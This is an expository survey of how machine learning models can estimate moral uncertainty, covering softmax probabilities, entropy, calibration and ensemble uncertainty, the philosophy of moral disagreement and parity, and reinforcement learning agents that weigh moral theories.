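# Estimating moral uncertainty and value conflict with machine learning models

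## Background: moral dilemmas and the probabilities models give

Machine learning models now answer moral questions, and most can attach a probability to the answer. Researchers study whether that probability, or some other number computed from the model, can be used to identify contested questions, and whether a model can name the conflicting values in them. There are benchmarks for this task, and there has been a prize competition. Much of the difficulty is in deciding what the number should measure.

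The running example is a family asking a nurse not to tell a patient that the illness is terminal. Such requests are common. Casellas, Guirro and Perini (2026), in *Delivering serious news in palliative care and its relationship with moral distress*, interviewed 18 Brazilian palliative-care physicians about the moral conflicts they meet. Families blocking disclosure came up seven times, and no other conflict came up more than three times. *Ethical issues in communication in a tertiary oncology center* lists the usual reasons for silence (keeping hope alive, sparing the patient distress, protecting trust in the doctor) and, against it, the patient's right to make informed decisions. An oncology nurse in China, interviewed for *Qualitative study on the perception of good death in patients*, said that staff usually comply when a family asks in advance. By contrast, *Staging prognostic discussions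 about glioblastoma* advises physicians to show respect for the family's values, explain that the team will not lie, and ask the patient how they want to receive the news.

A model that returns only the verdict "wrong to stay silent" leaves out all of this. If it could also flag the case as doubtful, the system around it could avoid steps that are hard to undo, pass the question to a person, or set out both sides. In *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) argue that, in general, people may never question a model that is 95% confident in a wrong answer, while high reported uncertainty lets someone step in before the decision. Some evidence suggests that moral advice needs uncertainty estimates. Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) compared language models with people on 1,618 real dilemmas and found that the models reproduced human judgments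 only where human consensus was high.

### From scores to probabilities

A classifier (a model that sorts inputs into fixed categories) computes a score, or logit, for each possible answer. Logits can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum. For two answers with scores a and b, the probability of the first is

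p = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

Suppose the question is whether the nurse would be wrong to stay silent, and a model gives "wrong" a score of 1.2 and "acceptable" a score of 0.8. The exponentials are 3.32 and 2.23, so the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.40. The probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 5.2 and 4.8 would give the same result. Equal scores give each answer a probability of 0.5, and a difference of about 2.2 gives the higher-scoring answer a probability of 0.9.

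Language models compute a score, or logit, for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, so comparing two choices takes the extra step of isolating the tokens that stand for them. *Dropouts in Confidence* (Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 open models on trolley-style dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one of two groups. The researchers began each reply with the word "Case", so that the natural next token was "1" or "2", and used softmax to turn those two logits alone into probabilities. The two tokens held about 98% of the models' probability on average, so leaving out the other tokens discarded very little.

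Researchers can also put the same question to a model many times and count the verdicts. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses this method and reports that the more a scenario's verdicts varied, the more likely they were to flip when the researchers altered the scenario. The correlations were modest, from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek. Asking the model to state its confidence in words takes fewer queries, though Gillis and Trappenberg consider these self-reports fragile.

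Training shapes all of these numbers. A classifier learns from examples that people have labelled, such as the ETHICS dataset, which has over 130,000 scenarios according to Hendrycks's course slides, *Machine Ethics*. Training adjusts the model to reduce a penalty called the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label. If the label is "wrong", a probability of 0.6 gives a loss of 0.51, 0.9 gives 0.11 and 0.99 gives 0.01.

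This loss is lowest in expectation when the model's probabilities equal the true frequencies of the labels, a standard result restated in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017). So if six people in ten would label the nurse's silence wrong, and the training data keeps every answer, the ideal output is 0.6. Real training departs from this ideal in at least two ways. First, many datasets keep only one label per case, and the loss on the nurse's case then falls as the model becomes more certain of the majority's answer. Second, training sets are finite, so a large network can learn to classify nearly all of its training examples correctly, and after that the loss still falls if the network becomes more confident.

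Guo and colleagues (2017) found that a classifier can become more accurate while its probabilities get worse. In their tests on images, the average confidence of a small, older-style network matched its accuracy. A 110-layer network was more accurate, but its confidence was well above its accuracy. During one stretch of training, its test error fell from 29% to 27% while its probabilities on the test images got worse. The study covered image and document classifiers, and how far its results apply to current language models is an open question.

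### Predictive entropy

Predictive entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible answers. For two answers with probabilities p and 1 − p it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is measured in bits. At p = 0.5 each term is 0.5, so the entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for two answers. It falls to about 0.97 bits at p = 0.6, about 0.47 bits at p = 0.9 (where the terms are 0.14 and 0.33), and zero at p = 1. With more than two answers the maximum is higher (2 bits for four answers), and researchers often divide by it to get a normalized entropy between 0 and 1.

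The entropy curve is very flat near its peak at 0.5. Kwon and colleagues approximate entropy there as 1 − 0.72d², where d is the gap between the two probabilities. A 60/40 split has a gap of 0.2, so its entropy is only about 0.03 bits below the maximum, whereas raising the larger probability from 0.8 to 0.9 lowers entropy by 0.25 bits. A rule that flags everything above 0.95 bits would therefore flag both an even split and a clear 60/40 lean. Entropy also doesn't show which verdict a model favors. In the nurse's case, it is the same whether a model gives 0.9 to "wrong" or to "acceptable".

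### Calibration and AUROC

Calibration is how closely a model's stated probabilities match how often its predictions are correct. In Guo and colleagues' example, a model that makes 100 predictions, each with confidence 0.8, is calibrated if 80 are correct. The common summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the gap between average confidence and accuracy, averaged over groups of predictions with similar confidence and weighted by group size. If a model gets 70 of 100 predictions right at confidence 0.9 and 60 of another 100 right at 0.6, the gaps are 0.2 and 0, so the ECE is 0.1.

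A prediction on a moral dataset counts as correct if it matches the label chosen by the annotators (the people who labelled the examples). If a moral classifier is perfectly calibrated, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% probability will match the annotators' labels, but calibration doesn't measure whether the annotators were right.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half. Suppose a researcher uses entropy to find contested cases, meaning cases on which a stated group of people is substantially divided. Two contested cases have entropies of 0.97 and 0.72, and three clear ones have 0.88, 0.47 and 0.08. The contested case has the higher entropy in five of the six possible pairs of a contested and a clear case, all except 0.72 against 0.88, so the AUROC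 is 5/6, or 83%. Guessing gives 50%. *PredictaBoard* (2025) notes that the values for guessing and for perfect ranking do not depend on how common the positives are, which is useful when contested cases are rare.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a strictly increasing transformation leaves AUROC unchanged, though it can change calibration. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) includes a short proof. The transformation preserves the order of every pair of scores, so each pair contributes the same amount to AUROC as before.

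If a model gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.8 on 100 cases and 0.6 on another 100, and is correct on 80 and 60 of them respectively, it is perfectly calibrated. Dividing its logits by a temperature of one quarter sharpens the probabilities, raising the 0.8s to 0.996 and the 0.6s to 0.835. The answers and the order of the cases by confidence stay the same, so the AUROC for using confidence to separate correct from incorrect answers stays at 62%. But the expected calibration error (ECE) rises from 0 to about 0.22.

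The change also undermines any rule with a fixed threshold. Before it, the less confident cases had an entropy of 0.97 bits, so a rule that refers everything above 0.9 bits to a person would have caught them. Afterwards their entropy is 0.65 bits, and the rule catches nothing. The ranking of cases stays the same, so it can still be used to pick the twenty most doubtful out of a hundred, but the entropy can't be quoted as a degree of uncertainty.

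A model can do perfectly at either ranking or calibration and badly at the other. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) describes a model that returns a number just below 0.5 for every negative case and just above 0.5 for every positive one, so it ranks the cases perfectly but is very poorly calibrated. If annotators labelled 60% of a dataset's cases "wrong", a model that returns 0.6 for every case is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 50%.

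Adjusting the temperature can also correct poor calibration. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes trying different temperatures on held-out labelled data and keeping the one with the lowest calibration error. Guo and colleagues found this single adjustment surprisingly effective. A more recent survey by Gillis and Trappenberg reports that such corrections help on data that resembles the held-out set but work less well when the data shifts. So a model tuned on short, tidy scenarios may well be miscalibrated on a real family's request.

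### Uncertainty within and between models

A single model's probability leaves open whether another model, just as well supported by the data, would have given a different one. To find out, researchers train several models on the same task, for example from different random starting points, and compare them. The group is an ensemble. Its total uncertainty is the entropy of its average prediction, and that total splits exactly into two parts:

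entropy of the average = average of the entropies + remainder

The average entropy of the plausible models' predictions measures the uncertainty that remains within each model. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty and usually attribute it to noise or ambiguity in the data. The rest of the total uncertainty, called mutual information in information theory, comes from differences between the models' predictions. This is usually called epistemic uncertainty, and in principle more data reduces it.

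Here is the split for four imaginary models judging the nurse's case, with entropies in bits.

| Probability of "wrong" from each model | Average | Total | Within models | Between models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

The average probability is 0.5 in every row, so the total uncertainty is always 1 bit. But every model in the first row gives a probability of 0.5, while in the second row half the models give 0 and half give 1, so half must be wrong about the label. The average alone does not distinguish these cases.

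In the last row, two models lean towards "wrong" and two towards "acceptable", which looks like disagreement about the verdict, but the formula assigns that disagreement only 0.03 bits. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) raised several objections of this kind in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. For example, a learner that has no information, and so treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, should have the greatest possible epistemic uncertainty. The formula gives it about 0.28 bits, far less than a learner that has narrowed the options to exactly 0 or exactly 1. Gillis and Trappenberg review later measures that compare models pair by pair and avoid some of these problems, but they leave the choice among these measures to testing.

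The split also depends on what counts as a model. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) considers treating the whole ensemble as one predictor. Disagreement between members then becomes part of that predictor's own entropy, so the 1 bit in the second row moves from "between" to "within" although the predictions stay the same. Gillis and Trappenberg therefore call the split a modelling convention rather than a property of the data. They also cite a 2025 result by Kirsch that the epistemic part collapses across supposedly independent models as scale grows, so agreement among large models may be weak evidence that a question is settled.

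Papers also use the same formula to measure different things. Kwon and colleagues average over scenarios instead of over models, so their mutual information measures how much one model's answer depends on the scenario, not how much models disagree.

The same arithmetic applies outside ethics, where its interpretation is often fairly clear. If a model gives a probability of 0.5 that a blurred photograph shows a cat rather than a dog, a sharper photograph would settle the question. It is less clear what 0.5 means when the question is whether the nurse would be wrong to stay silent. More labelled examples of the nurse's case would help models predict how people label it, but it is much less obvious that they would help anyone know what the nurse should do. It is also unclear what kind of human uncertainty the number corresponds to. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) distinguishes disagreement between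 people from one person's hesitation over competing considerations, and an even split in a model's output could correspond to either. The number may even depend more on the model than on the question, since Kwon and colleagues found that confidence varied more between models than between moral dimensions.

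## Moral uncertainty, disagreement, value conflict and missing detail

If a model gives a probability of 0.5 that the nurse would be wrong to stay silent, there are at least four possible explanations.

- Moral uncertainty is a person's lack of certainty about what is morally right or valuable, even when they know the non-moral facts.
- Moral disagreement is a difference between people's moral judgments of the same case.
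- A value conflict is a case in which two things worth caring about support different actions, whether or not anyone doubts the verdict.
- Missing detail is a gap in a description, which leaves out facts on which the moral verdict depends.

Philosophers often express moral uncertainty as credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1. Someone might have a credence of 0.7 in a theory that forbids all lying and 0.3 in one that judges acts by their consequences. *Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) describes moral uncertainty as the puzzle of what to do if you believe different ethical theories to different extents.

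Moral uncertainty, disagreement, value conflict and missing detail often occur together, but each can occur alone. Suppose a murderer asks where his intended victim is hiding. Telling him would be honest and lying would protect the victim, so there is a value conflict, but hardly anyone doubts that lying is right. Kant is the famous exception. Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, reads him as forbidding even lies told to relieve distress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* retells a similar case from Plato, in which it would be wrong to return a borrowed weapon to a friend who is out of his mind, even though repaying debts matters.

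Two people can be certain of opposite answers to a question about abortion. The average of their answers, 0.5, describes neither person's view. Abortion usually involves a value conflict too, so a clearer example of disagreement alone is two people who are certain of opposite answers to whether insects matter morally in themselves, because that question doesn't set one value against another.

A single person can also be undecided about insects. If she is unsure only because she doesn't know whether insects feel pain, more biological research might resolve her doubt. But she could know exactly what an insect feels and still be unsure whether such a simple creature matters morally. This second kind of doubt is moral uncertainty, and she can have it without disagreeing with anyone or having to weigh competing values.

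"I took the money" could describe a theft, a wage or a lottery prize. Readers who imagine different facts will give different verdicts. This looks like moral disagreement in a dataset, but the readers are judging different cases. If they knew the whole story, they would probably agree and be sure of their verdicts.

| Case | Moral uncertainty | Moral disagreement | Value conflict | Missing detail |
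|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying to a murderer | Hardly any | Hardly any | Yes | No |
| Two people certain of opposite views on abortion | No | Yes | Usually | No |
| Two people certain of opposite views on insects | No | Yes | No | No |
| One person undecided about insects | Yes | No | No | No |
| "I took the money" | No | No | No | Yes |

The nurse's case can involve all four. The patient's right to know conflicts with sparing the patient distress, health workers disagree about what to do, and the nurse may be unsure how much each consideration should count. The description also leaves out whether the patient has ever said how much they want to know. Asking would supply that detail, and if the patient has clearly said "don't tell me", much of the conflict would disappear too. If the patient wants to know everything, the family's request remains, and people may still disagree about how much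 it should count.

### Duties that lose and values that clash

Ross's theory explains how a case can involve a value conflict and still have a clear verdict. He calls keeping a promise a *prima facie* duty, meaning that an act that keeps a promise would be a duty if it had no other morally significant feature. He lists seven kinds of *prima facie* duty, without claiming that the list is complete: fidelity (which covers keeping promises and not lying), reparation, gratitude, justice, beneficence, self-improvement and not injuring others. What a person actually ought to do depends on all the features of the act together, much as a body's movement depends on all the forces acting on it.

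A duty still matters when another duty outweighs it. According to Ross, someone who breaks a promise in order to relieve another person's distress should feel compunction, though not shame, and should make it up to the person they let down.

Ross didn't think that adding up the good would settle these conflicts. If keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good and breaking it would produce 1,001 for somebody else, he thought the promise should be kept. Only a much greater difference would justify breaking it, but he gave no formula for how much greater. He held that the general principles of duty are as certain as mathematics, while judgments about particular acts are only "more or less probable opinions", because no principle determines how the duties combine and nobody can foresee all the effects of an act. So even the lie to the murderer is not certainly right. But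 Ross calls a judgment certain only if it is self-evident or follows from something self-evident, so his view is compatible with a credence of 0.99 that the lie is right.

Ross was a pluralist who thought there are several basic moral considerations that don't reduce to one. A monist thinks there is only one, such as happiness. Berlin's pluralism in *Two Concepts of Liberty* is more pessimistic. He says people must choose between "ends equally ultimate", and that achieving some means sacrificing others. He thought certainty about such choices was impossible in principle, even in a world of wholly good and rational people with wholly clear ideas. If he is right, a model with unlimited data would still leave some questions open.

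Pluralism differs from relativism. A pluralist can believe in many values without believing that all value systems are equally true (*Value Pluralism*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2006).

Bernard Williams and Michael Stocker defended pluralism by arguing that people can reasonably regret what they gave up even when they chose correctly, which would be odd if they had simply chosen more of a single good over less of it. Thomas Hurka replied that a monist can explain this regret. If you give ten units of pleasure to one person instead of five to another, you can regret that the other person got none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on pluralism objects that this regret isn't moral, because for this monist only the total amount of pleasure matters morally. Fives (2024) argues that Williams needs a further step to explain why anyone should regret not acting on a reason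 that was outweighed. I think regret is fairly weak evidence about the structure of value, but the dispute shows that people can be confident in a verdict and still feel a sense of loss.

Conflicts between duties also raise a logical puzzle. Suppose the nurse has promised the patient full answers and the family silence, and each promise creates an obligation.

1. The nurse ought to tell the patient.
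2. The nurse ought to stay silent.
3. If someone ought to do one thing and ought to do another, they ought to do both (the agglomeration rule).
4. If someone ought to do something, they can do it.

Together these imply that the nurse can both tell the patient and stay silent, which is impossible. Williams kept both obligations and rejected agglomeration. Beirlaen, in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, agrees that such conflicts are possible but finds this solution too crude. He instead makes agglomeration conditional on the principle that "ought" implies "can". The puzzle doesn't arise in this form on Ross's theory, because only one of the two *prima facie* duties becomes the nurse's actual duty.

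Philosophers disagree about whether genuine moral dilemmas exist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on dilemmas, Kant, Mill and Ross all assumed that an adequate moral theory would rule them out. Bagnoli (2017), in *Dilemmas, Moral*, defines them as cases in which conflicting moral claims bind a person and further deliberation can't resolve the conflict. Her example is Sartre's student, torn between joining the Resistance and looking after his mother. The student could be certain that both claims are real, so it would be misleading to describe him only as someone who hasn't yet found the answer.

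### Ties, parity and ignorance

The philosopher Ruth Chang argues in *Hard Choices* (2017) that two options may not be equally good even when neither seems better. In her example, you taste lemon sorbet and apple pie, and neither tastes better to you. Adding whipped cream improves the pie, but you still don't prefer it to the sorbet. If the plain pie and the sorbet had been exactly equal, the improved pie would have to be better than the sorbet, so they weren't equal. Chang calls this the small improvement argument.

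1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. An improved version, A+, is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. If A and B were equally good, A+ would be better than B. So A and B are not equally good.

The same thing can happen in the nurse's case. Someone torn between telling the patient today and waiting until the patient asks might agree that a private room would make telling better, and still be torn. Chang explains this by arguing that such options are "on a par", a fourth way for things to compare, besides better, worse and equal.

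The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, by Andersson and Hsieh (2025), sets out rival explanations. One is that one option is better but we don't know which. Joseph Raz thought that such options can't be compared at all. John Broome thinks the difficulty is vagueness. It may be indeterminate which option is better, just as counting a man's hairs may not settle whether he is bald. Derek Parfit thought that some comparisons are imprecise and would remain so even if we knew all the facts.

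Chang responds to the ignorance explanation by arguing that you can hardly be ignorant of which dessert tastes better to you right now. She also argues that, in at least some other hard choices, people can be practically certain that neither option is better and that the two aren't equal. Her reasoning is more convincing for desserts than for ethics, where a realist will say that nobody's judgment makes the answer true.

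She also argues that options that are hard to compare are still comparable. Mozart and Michelangelo seem hard to rank for creativity, but a bad enough sculptor is clearly less creative than Mozart. A series of sculptors, each slightly better than the last, could run from the bad one up to Michelangelo. If no small step can turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that if "comparable" is vague, the argument is probably the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. If the term is precise, he says, the argument either assumes its conclusion or has no force against an opponent.

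Whoever is right, a probability divided between two answers cannot represent these distinctions. If the two options are tied or on a par, the credences in "telling is better" and "waiting is better" should both be 0. Under ignorance, one of them is better, and each claim may deserve a credence of 0.5. But a model's two probabilities must add up to 1, and if nothing favors either answer, the natural output is an even split. So a tie, parity and ignorance would all appear as 0.5.

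In principle, changing the case could help separate them.

| Why neither option is favored | After a small improvement to telling | After learning everything relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Tie | Telling is better | Still a tie |
| Parity | Telling may still not be better | Still on a par |
| Ignorance | Telling is slightly more likely to be better | The better option is known |

For example, suppose you think the difference in value between telling and waiting could be anything from −10 to 10, with every value equally likely. Improving telling by 1 raises the probability that telling is better only from 0.5 to 0.55. If the two options were tied, the same improvement should raise that probability to 1. This test could expose a tie, but it would be much worse at separating parity from ignorance, which Chang explicitly distinguishes in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*. Separating parity from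 ignorance takes more knowledge, and in ethics it is often unclear what that knowledge would be. Researchers could also offer a model extra answers, such as "equally good" and "neither better nor equal", but the model would have to learn to use them properly.

### The argument from disagreement to uncertainty

Suppose 40% of a group reject a verdict that you accept. Taking this as a reason for doubt requires an argument along these lines.

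1. People divide on the case.
2. Some people on the other side are as well placed to judge it as you are.
3. If you learn that an equally well-placed judge disagrees with you, you should move towards that judge's view.
4. So you should be less certain.

Philosophers call two people epistemic peers when they are equally well placed to judge a question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on disagreement, philosophers as a group began to study disagreement between peers rigorously only in the 21st century, so much about it is unsettled.

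People who give different answers about a case may not disagree morally. They may have imagined different facts, as with "I took the money", or answered different questions. Ross separates whether an act is right from whether the person deserves blame, so two people might agree that the nurse's silence was wrong, but one might still call it acceptable because the nurse meant well. Researchers can partly address this problem by specifying the facts and the question, then asking again. If people still give different answers, that is better evidence of moral disagreement.

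Even when the division is real, the people on the other side may not be peers, because they may have an interest in the outcome, lack relevant experience or have answered in a hurry. Opinion was once divided on slavery, and the views of people who profited from it were poor evidence that it was permissible. Lougheed (2019) raises a more general problem. If peers must have exactly the same evidence and abilities, few real disagreements are between peers. If peers can differ slightly, that difference could explain the disagreement away.

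One reply is to weaken the premise so that it requires only that you have no good reason to think yourself more likely to be right, which covers many more cases. If you dismiss someone as biased only because they reached a verdict you think is wrong, you are assuming what is in dispute. A financial interest is a better reason, since you could discover it without knowing which side they took. In ethics it is often hard to tell whether a reason is independent of the dispute in this way, because people tend to judge who has good moral judgment partly by the verdicts they reach.

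Conciliationism is the claim that you should move towards a peer's view when you disagree. In its best-known form, you give your peer's view the same weight as your own, so if your credence is 0.9 and your peer's is 0.1, both of you should move to 0.5. Defenders compare this with two equally reliable thermometers that give different readings, where it would be arbitrary to trust one just because it is yours. On steadfast views, it can be rational to stand firm. Peter van Inwagen (1996), for example, argued that you may have an insight that you can't communicate and that the other person lacks. But your opponent may feel the same way, so the feeling alone gives an outsider no reason to favor either of you.

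Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* lists three problems with conciliationism. Beliefs would follow opinions instead of evidence. Disagreement is so widespread that conciliationism could lead to scepticism. And because philosophers disagree about conciliationism itself, a conciliationist who meets a committed opponent seems bound to give it up.

I don't think these objections defeat the argument about moral cases. A careful judge's opinion is itself some evidence. The scepticism would also be limited, since few well-placed judges defend torturing people for fun. Jon Matheson, whose version the symposium discusses, accepts that awareness of widespread disagreement leaves people with much less justification for their controversial beliefs. The self-defeat objection is harder to answer, though someone who becomes less confident in conciliationism may still have some reason to follow it. Justin's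 *More Hope for Conciliationism* reports that the view has met severe criticism, but defends it.

Another objection comes from relativism, the view that moral claims are true or false only relative to the standards of a person or culture. If the nurse's silence is wrong by one culture's standards and acceptable by another's, two people can disagree about it without either being mistaken, so neither needs to become less certain. But people who share a culture's standards can still disagree about what those standards imply, and the argument still applies to them. Someone who is unsure whether relativism is true can't use it to dismiss disagreement entirely.

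So the argument gives some reason for doubt when careful, informed people disagree about the same fully described case, but it doesn't establish how much. A 60/40 split doesn't by itself justify a credence of 0.6. Suppose there is a correct answer, both answers start out equally likely, and each of 100 judges independently has a 60% chance of being correct. If 60 of them answer "wrong" and 40 answer "acceptable", the odds in favor of "wrong" are 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1, so the credence should be above 0.999. Real judges share teachers, religions and newspapers, so their errors aren't independent and the odds should be far less extreme. If most of them share a bias, the majority view may even be evidence for the incorrect answer. Turning a split into a credence requires assumptions about how reliable and how independent the judges are, and there is no agreed way to check a moral judge's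 reliability.

The argument is also about how certain people should be, which may differ greatly from how certain they are. If two people with opposite views on abortion each report complete confidence, a survey would correctly record no uncertainty in either, while a conciliationist would say both should have some.

### Whether data or reflection could reduce moral uncertainty

More facts can fill in missing detail, but what would reduce moral uncertainty depends partly on what moral claims are about.

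A moral realist thinks some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Ross, for example, held that the moral order is as much a part of the nature of the universe as the structure that arithmetic describes. On this view, uncertainty about whether insects matter is ignorance of a fact, and careful reflection might reduce it. Ross thought people come to see the general principles of duty through experience and reflection, as they do with mathematical axioms. But he thought that in particular cases, reflection makes people more likely to do their duty but never certain of it.

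Moral realism doesn't guarantee that every moral question has a single best answer. If telling the patient and waiting are on a par, a person who knew everything would know that and still have no better option to pick. They would have no moral uncertainty, but there would still be no basis for favoring either answer in a two-answer output. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bernard Williams* reports Williams's related view that rationality requires people to see conflicts between beliefs as ultimately removable but doesn't require them to see ethical conflicts that way.

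For a relativist, the uncertainty is about what the relevant standards imply. Someone unsure what their own standards imply about insects could examine their other commitments and try to make them consistent, while someone unsure about a culture's standards could study that culture. This can reduce uncertainty up to a point, but if the standards don't cover insects, or have conflicting implications in the nurse's case, there may be nothing further to find out.

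Relativists and realists also interpret labels differently. If a relativist identifies a culture's standards with its members' considered judgments, a large, careful survey of those members comes close to measuring moral truth for that culture. A realist treats the same survey as testimony, whose value depends on how well the respondents judge moral questions.

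## Systems that act on a weighting of moral theories

A program that weighs several moral theories needs each theory in a form it can compute, a way to compare the theories' scores, and a credence for each theory. The standard rule is to pick the action with the highest expected choiceworthiness, the average of the theories' scores for that action, weighted by the credence in each theory. Researchers have built a few such programs, mostly as small demonstrations. They have put most of their effort into comparing the scores and much less into finding the credences.

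### Moral theories as reward functions

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and learns which ones earn the most reward over time. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) gave their agents a separate reward function for each moral theory. They tested the agents in small grid worlds based on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless someone intervenes. If the agent is standing on a switch when the trolley reaches a fork, the trolley turns onto a side track and hits one bystander instead.

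The utilitarian reward function subtracts a point for each person harmed. The deontological function, which represents theories that judge acts by rules, subtracts points only for harm the agent causes. The number of people on the main track, X, varies from 1 to 10.

| Theory | Switch (one person hit) | Do nothing (X people hit) |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −X |
| Deontology | −1 | 0 |

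Ecoffet and Lehman gave the agent credences as an input in their experiments and did not estimate them. They suggest that a designer could choose the credences or survey the people affected. Training covered a wide range of credences, so the same agent could act on any it received. The researchers then mapped the agent's choices for 300 splits of credence and 300 values of X.

The simplest design adds up the theories' rewards, weighted by credence, and trains an ordinary agent on the total. However, the theories have no common unit. Suppose five people are on the main track and the credence in utilitarianism is c. Switching has an expected choiceworthiness of −1 and doing nothing has −5c, so the agent should switch if c is above 0.2. Multiplying all the deontological scores by ten would leave that theory's preferences unchanged but raise the threshold to 0.71. Ecoffet and Lehman trained agents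 on both versions and found that they behaved differently. They argue that there is no fact about which scale is right, so they looked for rules under which a theory's influence depends on its credence and not on its units.

### Two ways for theories to vote

Their first method, Nash voting, treats each theory as a player with its own neural network. Every theory starts an episode with the same voting budget. At each step, it votes for or against each action, and the program subtracts the size of those votes from its budget. The program then multiplies each theory's votes by its credence, adds up the results for each action, and takes the action with the highest total. Each network learns to cast the votes that earn its theory the most reward, given how the other theories vote.

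In the basic trolley world, the theory with the higher credence always won the vote, however many people were on the track. Both theories used their whole voting budget on their preferred action, because there was no later decision to save it for. When an episode contained two trolley problems, training produced voting strategies that held back some votes in case the next problem mattered more, and the number of people began to affect the outcome.

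Nash voting also missed compromises. In another scenario, the agent could push a large man in front of the trolley (−1 for utilitarianism, −4 for deontology), switch to a track with two people on it (−2 and −1), or do nothing (−X and 0). Switching is neither theory's top choice, but it comes close to satisfying both. The agent never chose it, apart from a few artifacts. It sometimes did when each network was trained without information about which theory it was facing, so part of the problem was that the networks had learned to vote tactically.

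Variance voting removes the tactics by calculating each theory's vote from its values:

vote = credence × (value of the action − average value of all the actions) / typical spread

An action's value is the total reward expected under the theory if the agent takes that action and then keeps following the combined votes. The typical spread is a standard deviation measuring how much the actions' values differ, averaged over the situations the agent meets.

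Suppose, for simplicity, that switching is the agent's only decision and X is equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 10. The typical spread is then 0.5 for deontology and about 2.6 for utilitarianism. With two people on the track, the agent switches if the credence in utilitarianism is above 0.84. With ten people, the threshold falls to 0.37. X affects the decision only because the spread is an average over many situations. If the program calculated the spread separately for each decision, the two options would always be the same number of standard deviations apart, and X would have no effect.

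Variance voting also found the compromise in the world with the large man, provided the credences were fairly close. But when Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action, worth −300 to utilitarianism and −10 to deontology, the agent did nothing in many cases where it had previously switched. This happened even though neither theory ever favors doomsday. The action increases the spread of utilitarian values much more than that of deontological values, which shrinks the utilitarian vote on every other action. In the simplified example, the credence in utilitarianism needed to switch with ten people on the track rises from 0.37 to about 0.78.

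Deleting an action that every theory rejects would fix this case, but adding a third theory with a tiny credence that assigns doomsday a high value would bring the problem back. Nash voting did not have this problem. By Arrow's impossibility theorem, a deterministic voting rule that isn't a dictatorship can't both respect unanimous preferences and ignore irrelevant options, so Ecoffet and Lehman recommend choosing a method to suit the setting.

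"Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty" also describes complications that arise only when an agent makes several choices in sequence. In one simulated world, the agent has to lie to a guard before it can push a man to stop the trolley. With ordinary Q-learning, a standard training method, the utilitarian value estimates were calculated as if utilitarianism would also control the next step. Lying therefore received heavy utilitarian support, but utilitarianism then lost the vote on pushing. The agent lied and let the trolley run on, an outcome that neither theory favored. Learning each value from the action the agent actually takes next mostly solved this problem.

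The outcome can also depend on how theories are counted. Suppose casting n votes uses n² of a theory's budget, and each theory's budget is equal to its credence. With credences of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology, utilitarianism casts √0.6 = 0.77 votes and deontology casts √0.4 = 0.63, so the agent switches. Splitting deontology into two versions that agree about this case, with a credence of 0.2 each, raises its total to 2√0.2 = 0.89 votes, so the agent does nothing. Ecoffet and Lehman avoid this by giving every theory the same budget and multiplying its votes by its credence afterwards.

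The results are illustrations more than measurements. The researchers trained each variant only once. Nash voting often failed to settle, and in those cases they showed the plot they judged best represented the equilibrium. Variance voting was steadier, although they constructed an example in which it would cycle forever.

### Combining models trained on three theories

In *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023) applied expected choiceworthiness to text. They trained three copies of DeBERTa-v3, a language model suited to classification, on the utilitarianism, deontology and virtue sections of the ETHICS dataset. Crowdworkers wrote these sections, which only approximate the theories. For example, the utilitarian labels concern the well-being of the person described, not that of everyone affected.

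The utilitarian model outputs a score for an action directly. The deontological model's score is the probability that the action is permissible for someone whose role is "a human". For virtue ethics, the program finds which of 695 character traits best fits the action, then scores the action by how positive that trait word is.

The researchers gave consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics equal credence. They justified this with the PhilPapers survey of philosophers, in which support for the three theories was 32%, 31% and 37%, respectively. These figures describe disagreement among philosophers, so treating them as credences requires the same assumptions about reliability and independence as treating any other split of opinion that way.

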